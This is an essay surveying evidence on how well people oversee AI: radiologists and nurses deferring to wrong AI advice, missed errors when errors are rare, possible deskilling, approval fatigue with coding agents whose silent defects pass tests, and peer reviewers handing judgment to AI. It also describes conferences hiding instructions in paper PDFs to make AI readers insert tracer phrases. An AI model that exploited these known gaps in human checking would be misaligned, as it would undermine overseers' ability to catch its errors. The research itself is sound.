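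It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it was harsh. But they report that teachers rated a human grader's ability higher than an AI's in both the harsh and the lenient versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect was largest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but the differences between these groups are uncertain.

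Lack of effort could also have contributed. Working out the fair score required only counting the correct answers, but a teacher in a hurry might have left the 5 alone or changed it slightly. The incentive for completing the survey was a half-euro donation to charity. Goulas and colleagues do not report how long the teachers took, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether teachers checked an AI's score less, or checked it just as much but hesitated to overrule it.

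A trial could separate these explanations by giving two groups of experts the same wrong advice, labeled as a colleague's for one group and an AI's for the other, and giving a third group no advice. It would also need to record how long the experts worked and what they looked at. If experts searched less with advice than without it under both labels, advice in general would be reducing their effort. If they searched less only when the advice was labeled as an AI's, the label would be the cause. If they searched as much as the group without advice but still reached the wrong answer, the advice would have persuaded them.

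The group without advice is essential as a baseline. Without it, equal attention to wrong advice from a colleague and from an AI could mean either that experts were checking both carefully or that they had stopped checking both, as a radiologist might with an image that a trusted partner had already cleared.

Until someone runs such a trial, experts' own accounts are a rough guide. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly among having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents who look at an image again because the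 AI marked something are still checking it, but those who become more confident just because the AI agrees with them may not be.

### Why AI can still improve the average

The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported mammography screening with the standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes the trial's three reports. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

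The trial's interim results showed a 44 percent reduction in reading work. The AI scored every examination for risk, and most examinations then went to one radiologist instead of two. The savings came mainly from having fewer readings, so they do not mean that each radiologist looked less carefully. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, times were shorter because people read the same scans faster.

If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI, some of the cancers they missed should have appeared before the next screening. Such cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer of these cancers with AI support to 18 percent more. A large increase in missed cancers is very unlikely.

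To see how this can be true even if radiologists do much worse when the AI fails, let r be the share of cancers that the AI marks. Let g be the number of percentage points by which its marks raise the radiologists' detection rate for those cancers. Assume that detection of unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The overall detection rate then changes by r·g − (1 − r)·32 percentage points.

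In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI had marked 26 of 40 cancers (65 percent). Detection of the marked cancers would have to rise by about 17 points to offset the 32-point drop in detection of the unmarked ones. If the AI marked 80 percent of cancers, a gain of 8 points would be enough, and if it marked 90 percent, 3.6 points would be. Trials with planted errors measure the drop, while field trials measure the net effect of gains and losses. The drop may be larger or smaller when errors are rare.

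The experiment with nurses had a similar result. Misleading predictions hurt the nurses' performance almost twice as much as good predictions helped it. If all predictions were of these two extreme kinds, the nurses would do better on average with the AI as long as good predictions outnumbered misleading ones by about two to one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed emergency is usually far worse than a false alarm.

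The Swedish results are a good reason to use this AI in screening, but weak evidence that radiologists oversee it well. The AI could have produced the entire gain by finding cancers that two radiologists would have missed, even if the radiologists using it caught fewer of its errors than they would have by reading carefully on their own. To learn whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where it was wrong. Those cases are rare in ordinary screening, so experimenters plant errors, even though this makes the conditions artificial.

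AI assistance also helps less on average when the expert has to produce a diagnosis from a complex description. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians with access evidently failed to obtain, recognize or accept much of the useful information it could have provided. Experts can therefore underuse an AI's correct answers as well as trust its errors too much, and a warning against overreliance would address only the second problem.

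The average also depends on an error rate that the people using an AI may not know. The AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was wrong 30 percent of the time, far more often than one would expect from a modern mammography system, but hospitals have used worse tools without realizing it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice how often it was wrong.

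## How attention and skill change as checking goes on

In most of the experiments with wrong medical advice, participants encountered many errors in a single sitting. An overseer at work may check the same system for months and encounter an error in at most one of every hundred items. Over that time, people adjust to how rare errors are and get into the habit of approving. They may also lose some of the skill needed to check.

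### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates two reasons for missing an error. An overseer may have low sensitivity, meaning they cannot easily tell wrong items from correct ones. (In medicine, sensitivity means the share of cases that a test detects.) Or the overseer may have a high decision threshold, meaning an item must look very suspicious before they reject it. With a higher threshold, an overseer misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

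Suppose an overseer's suspicion of correct items follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their suspicion of wrong items follows the same curve around an average of 3. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, here 3. An overseer who rejects every item with suspicion above 1.5 misses 7 percent of the wrong items and rejects 7 percent of the correct ones. If the same overseer raises the threshold to 2.5, they miss 31 percent of the wrong items and reject only 0.6 percent of the correct ones.

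In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found a similar rise in misses among people searching for targets in a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). They missed 16 percent when 10 percent of the images contained a target.

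*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that when targets are rare, people substantially raise their threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets does not reliably change. It found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in threshold, so the average shift may be too high because studies with weak results went unpublished.

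For someone checking an AI, the targets are the AI's errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. The table shows what would happen if overseers missed errors at the same rates that people in Wolfe's experiment missed targets.

| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Share missed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The better AI still leaves fewer errors in the finished work, because the error rate falls much faster than the share of errors missed rises. But overseers catch fewer errors than a test might lead an employer to expect. Overseers tested on a sample in which half of the items are wrong will miss 7 percent of the errors. The employer would then expect them to miss 0.7 errors per 1,000 items from the best AI in the table, when they would actually miss three.

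Raising the threshold can be sensible. If a fraction p of items are wrong and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(p·k)]/d′. In the example with a d′ of 3 and errors in 1 percent of items, someone who considers both mistakes equally bad should set the threshold at about 3, even though they will then miss about half of the errors. The best threshold is 2.5 if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and 1.5 if it is 99 times as bad. Raising the threshold therefore does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the overseer adjusts to how common errors are without taking enough account of the stakes.

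Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12 percent of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists.

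The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but radiologists would presumably try harder when the patients seem real. The false alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the radiologists' threshold had changed, the false alarm rate should have fallen to about 10 percent. They may therefore also have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

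The rarity of each type of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches for illegal items by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. Still, an overseer who reliably catches an AI's usual errors could easily miss a dangerous one that occurs once in 10,000 items.

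### How this differs from fatigue and from choosing to check less

Fatigue builds up during a shift, and rest relieves it. In the vigilance experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit, people watch for brief signals and can miss one through a moment's inattention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, by contrast, stays on display until the expert moves on. A rested expert with plenty of time can still miss a rare target by dismissing a suspicious spot or ending the search too soon.

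Dell'Acqua's recruiter skips a check after weighing its value against the effort, and would check more if the stakes were higher. The effect of rare targets seems to depend less on deliberate choice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, such as making them wait before answering or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Inserting known targets, the idea behind seeded errors, did help. The title of the 2025 paper on intrinsic motivation indicates that motivation also makes some difference.

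The shift is probably smaller for overseers of AI than in many laboratory experiments, because overseers often never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that gave people feedback after every item, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find.

Some experiments that gave participants no feedback found no shift in their threshold. In some classification tasks, people even lowered their threshold and began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. Someone who reviews an AI's messages for rudeness could therefore become stricter as the AI becomes more polite.

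Overseers also have particular trouble noticing when a reliable system has failed to report something. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a false alarm that 67 percent of participants noticed and a missed target that only 34 percent noticed. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested 96 people with automation that was 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. They overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A likely reason is that a miss, unlike a false alarm, gives the overseer nothing to examine.

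### Approving an agent's work again and again

In the 40-minute experiment, people who overlooked the automation's failures came to trust it more. The same could happen to someone supervising an AI agent. Suppose the agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and the user notices 40 percent of these errors. The agent will seem to the user to be wrong only 4 percent of the time. If the user then checks less, they will notice even fewer errors, and the agent will seem even more reliable.

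Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. Their evidence comes mostly from earlier research on automation, studies of AI use in general and users' own reports, so it is unclear how large the effect is for people who supervise agents.

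They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts over many steps that the person has to keep track of. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

Companies that make agents can count how often users approve or interrupt the agents' actions, but approval rates have the same weakness as other rates of agreement with an AI that is usually right. A user who lets the agent work without approval may still be watching closely, ready to interrupt when something looks wrong. To judge how well a user oversees the agent, a company would need to know whether the agent's actions were right and what the user did to check them.

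Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected this information in a laboratory for *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, in which a coding agent wrote a Python function. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

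The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, though they did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had received or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a task-specific test.

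One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero. In 29 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the programmer had made no check specific to the task. More effort would have helped these programmers only if they had used it to look for what could go wrong.

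#### What an employer could observe

The programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they left a silent defect in the code. Asking overseers how sure they are would therefore identify few of the failures.

Their behavior was more informative, but no single measure reliably showed whether the checking had worked. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent more of that time without typing (62 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But finding a defect creates more work, so success may have partly caused the longer times. Eye movements did not consistently distinguish success from failure, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish them at all.

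Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Programmers who felt more thorough than usual were more likely to have fixed the defect, but those who generally rated themselves highly did not necessarily check more than those who gave low ratings.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so it did not seem to make people better at overseeing them or more careless.

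#### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert but that the effect fades quickly.

The evidence for this is weak because the 11 cases came from only six people. Programmers also fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the obvious failure in the same round. If the added alertness had merely faded, the six programmers should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9 percent. (The two groups add up to 13 fixed defects, but the paper's overall rate for this situation implies 14, so one of the counts is slightly wrong.)

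The programmers got better at checking over the session, fixing 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. They made additional checks about equally often in both halves, but in the second half they chose better checks and interpreted them better. This suggests that feedback may help, but six tasks are too few to show what happens after hundreds of approvals.

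#### Checking less on purpose

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had already done well. One described accepting work without checking it as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another admitted that, when very busy, they might accept unchecked work without noticing.

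One of the 36 programmers said the experiment's tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Programmers may therefore have missed some of the defects because they reasonably judged that the code did not matter. The high confidence ratings are harder to explain this way, because someone who knows they skipped a check should be less sure that the code is right.

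### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

Overseers who check too little can start checking again, but they may be unable to if they have lost the necessary skill. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

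The main comparison in *Augmentation or erosion* covers only colonoscopies done without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they had begun to use AI routinely, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). The margin of error on this drop of 6 percentage points is about 4.5 points before allowing for differences between doctors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

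The observational study compared the same clinics before and after a change, without a group of doctors who never used AI. If the later patients were healthier or the doctors busier, detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to skill. The review therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI to mark something.

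A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth, such as an adenoma) of 5 millimeters or more.

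| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points for the experienced doctors, so a drop as large as the one in Poland is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

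Both studies could be right. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, and in an earlier trial, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas. Doctors who searched less carefully might mainly miss small polyps. AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

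Learning with AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, linked training with AI to better performance in later colonoscopies. The sample is too small to settle the question, but an AI that points out growths could teach beginners what to look for.

### Giving up sooner after help from AI

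Randomized experiments can better show whether AI help makes people worse at working without it, but the available ones tested laypeople. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and others solved the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

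| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could get the answers from it. This removed 25 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI became available. The gap in correct answers between the groups was 6 percentage points, down from 16 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping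 could be due to chance.

Skipping problems explains only part of the AI group's worse performance. If the additional people who skipped a problem would have solved it about as often as those who tried, skipping accounts for a little under half of the gap in each experiment. The AI group also gave more wrong answers, perhaps because they tried less hard. But they had also had less practice, since the others had worked through all the earlier problems themselves, so they may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one.

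How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who had access to it but did not use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had it, probably because they were more capable or more motivated to begin with.

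These results are only weak evidence about professional overseers. The participants had used AI for about ten minutes on problems that did not matter to them, while a radiologist has years of practice and a professional reason to continue without help. Another limit is that the experiments tested solving problems, not finding errors in someone else's solution. Still, the results make it plausible that an expert who has grown used to quick answers will find unaided work more tiresome, and checking an AI properly often includes such work.

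### What would show that experts lose the ability to check

A convincing trial would test experts on items with known errors, then randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months. At the end, everyone would take a similar test, partly without AI and partly with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Comparing the two groups would rule out the changes in patients or workload that might explain the Polish result. Such a trial would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group to reliably detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28 to 22 percent, and more to allow for differences between doctors.

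The test would have to measure false alarms as well as misses. If the experts who had used AI missed more errors but also had fewer false alarms, they might only have raised their threshold for flagging an error. More misses without fewer false alarms would mean that their sensitivity had fallen.

Lower sensitivity could still result from less effort. To check, the researchers could offer a large reward for accuracy in part of the test and record how long the experts worked and where they looked. If the experts performed as well as before with the reward, they would have kept their ability but stopped using it fully. If they searched as thoroughly as the other group and still missed more errors, that would be good evidence of lost skill. Testing them again after a few weeks of unaided work would show whether they could recover it with practice.

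## Reviewers and raters who pass the judging to an AI

Some people who are paid or trusted to give a judgment let an AI write it and submit it as their own. This goes further than skipping a check, because the person may contribute little besides their name. The best field data come from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for little pay, and from scientists who review papers for machine-learning conferences.

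### Crowd workers

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, about six months after ChatGPT's release. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for online tasks, they paid workers a dollar to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They expected the task to take a person around four minutes.

The researchers trained a classifier to detect AI-written summaries, using human-written texts from an earlier study and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was right about 99 percent of the time on examples it had not seen in training. It rated 21 of 46 new summaries (46 percent) as more than 50 percent likely to be AI-written, and 15 (33 percent) as at least 98 percent likely. Because the sample is so small, the margins of error around these two estimates together span 20 to 61 percent.

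The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Another 13 contained pasted text but shared little wording with the original abstract, and the classifier labeled ten of those as AI-written. The two methods broadly agree, although five typed summaries are too few to show that the classifier rarely mislabels human writing as AI-written. The task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so AI use on other tasks may have been lower.

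Later estimates of AI use differed widely between recruitment platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes the same five-minute survey run on Prolific and MTurk. The researchers flagged 8 percent of 50 Prolific participants as using AI, compared with 84 percent of 49 on MTurk. About two fifths of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or even been the same person.

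There seems to be no comparable estimate for expert annotators, such as doctors who label scans. The most similar group with field data is peer reviewers, who are experts and mostly work unpaid.

### How many peer reviews come from an AI

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, so outsiders can analyze them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on all the reviews for the 2026 conference. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi's company sells the detector, but when the company tested it on reviews from the 2022 conference, it classified no human review as fully AI-generated.

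AI-written reviews are harder to distinguish from reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished, which ICLR allowed. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on old human reviews and on AI versions with varying amounts of human input. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) Pangram's detector recognized 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. But it also classified 3.1 percent of the AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated, so Saha and colleagues warn that the 21 percent figure may be too high.

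Polishing can't explain much of it. Even if an AI had polished all the other reviews, these error rates would imply that about 19 percent were fully AI-generated. A bigger uncertainty is how many reviewers wrote down a few points and had an AI expand them into a review. Those reviewers made at least part of the judgment themselves, but a detector may not be able to distinguish their reviews from fully AI-generated ones.

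*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector, called EditLens, with a new one on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors flagged AI involvement in most reviews, but their counts of fully AI-written reviews differ almost fivefold. Nobody knows the reviews' true categories, so this comparison can't show which detector is right.

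#### Reviews written under a ban

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had better evidence in 2026, because it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers enforced the ban. They hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any AI reading it to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review. The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI.

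That is only about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban, but the method misses anyone who rewrites the AI's text or pastes in only part of the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from two other measures. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using an AI. In a sample of reviews by people the organizers had randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram's detector classified only 48 percent as human-written.

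None of these figures measures how much thought a reviewer put in. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 51 reviewers caught using AI in more than half of their reviews had effectively outsourced their thinking. This is plausible, but a hidden phrase proves only that an AI read the paper and that some of the AI's text ended up in the review, and the reviewer could have read the paper closely first.

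### How AI-written reviews differ

Emi found that reviews with more AI text were longer and gave higher scores, and describes AI reviews as wordy and focused on superficial complaints, such as requests for a larger test set. Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers let the AI do the judging, since using AI only to polish the writing would not change a score. But reviewers who use AI may be more lenient, or may have been assigned better papers.

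The ICML trial avoids this problem. The organizers took reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and randomly assigned them to the ban or to a permissive policy, which allowed AI for understanding the paper and polishing text but prohibited it for evaluating the paper or drafting the review. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 200 characters longer.

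This result is less conclusive than it looks, because many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway. According to the detector, the permissive policy lowered the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. If this was the real change in AI use, the trial's results are consistent with AI use moving a review's score by up to half a point in either direction. In the survey, AI use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies, which would narrow the range to about a tenth of a point in either direction. We can't learn much from either calculation about reviewers who let an AI do the judging, since both policies prohibited this.

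Some reviewers still passed part of the judging to an AI. Of the permissive-policy reviewers in the survey, 16 percent said an AI had drafted an outline or part of their review, and 15 percent said they had used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the rules. Of all reviewers who used AI, two thirds said it reduced their effort and three quarters said it improved their reviews. One reviewer said the AI may have influenced them to change their final judgment.

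### What the conferences did

ICML removed the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban. The Transmitter quotes Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, as saying that researchers overwhelmingly supported the hidden instructions, though some scientists decried them, according to its headline.

ICLR was more cautious about relying on detectors. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the organizers ran two detectors on every review. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organizers told the area chair (the senior researcher responsible for the paper), who considered this as one sign of low quality. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews lost their place in the reviewer pool.

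ICLR has since begun asking reviewers who use AI to judge the paper themselves first. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an AI to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the AI, which organizers can compare with the final review. The policy prohibits reviewers from having an AI write the "original" assessment, but it cannot prevent them from doing so.

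The AAAI conference instead provided one clearly labeled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to the human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

### AI feedback that made reviewers do more

AI can help reviewers without replacing their work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI commented on reviews about an hour after people submitted them. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, or suggested rephrasing rude remarks. The researchers designed it not to add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore it.

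One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, an AI model. The system flagged that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Reviewers revised 27 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9 percent of reviews in the control group. Being selected for feedback lengthened a review by 14 words on average, counting reviews that nobody revised. Authors later wrote 6 percent longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, who then wrote 5.5 percent longer responses. The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

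This suggests that the feedback increased effort, though Thakkar and colleagues did not measure time, and some reviewers may have asked another AI to make the revisions. Two AI researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases without knowing which was which, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. People also tend to overrate long reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

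The timing and content of the AI's help probably both mattered. Reviewers had to form a view before the AI commented, and most comments left them with more work to do. An AI that offers a finished review lets reviewers see its judgment before forming their own and leaves them with less work.

### Why a hidden AI judgment is worse than a careless one

A rater who copies from an AI submits the AI's mistakes as human labels, which can look like confirmation. Ordinary carelessness adds noise that other raters can partly cancel out and an employer can detect as disagreement.

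Suppose researchers test an AI by comparing its yes-or-no labels with human ones. The AI and the annotators are each right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what happens if 40 percent of the human labels are really guesses or copies of the AI's answers.

| Human labels | Agreement with the AI | AI errors that the human label contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 68% | 80% |
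| 40% random guesses | 61% | 68% |
| 40% copied from the AI | 81% | 48% |

Guessing makes the AI look worse than it is, so someone may investigate, but copying from that AI makes it look better and hides 40 percent of the errors the annotators would otherwise have exposed. If the annotators copy from a different AI, the damage depends on how often the two AIs make the same mistakes.

Adding more annotators helps only if they work separately. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) follows the common practice of having five people label each item independently and accepting a label that at least three of them choose. If each person is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. This falls to 90 percent if two of the five copy the same AI, which is also right 80 percent of the time. If three copy it, the AI's answer always becomes the majority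 label, so accuracy falls to 80 percent.

Labels made without AI are valuable even in small numbers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that 100 human annotations protected researchers from false findings better than sophisticated corrections based on AI labels. That protection would weaken if an AI had produced some of the 100 annotations. Developers who train AI on human judgments face the same problem, because they may unknowingly be training it to agree with another AI.

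Ordinary deference to an AI's suggestion also makes overseers' judgments less independent, but an employer who provides the AI knows that they saw its answer and can allow for this. A conference that receives three similar reviews may mistake them for three separate opinions.

### Whether the AI's judgment might be better anyway

An AI may well write a better review than a tired expert. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had deliberately put in a paper. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some flaws of this kind.

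AI can also outperform reviewers who are not in a hurry. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts at a Harvard service that gives scholars feedback on drafts. Another company's AI judged the AI reviews better on every criterion, as did a group of former journal editors who assessed a sample. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

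This is strong evidence that AI can give authors useful advice, but the Harvard service asked reviewers to suggest improvements, not to decide whether a journal should publish the paper. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers, or what would happen if AI replaced reviewers throughout a field. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. In one, human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

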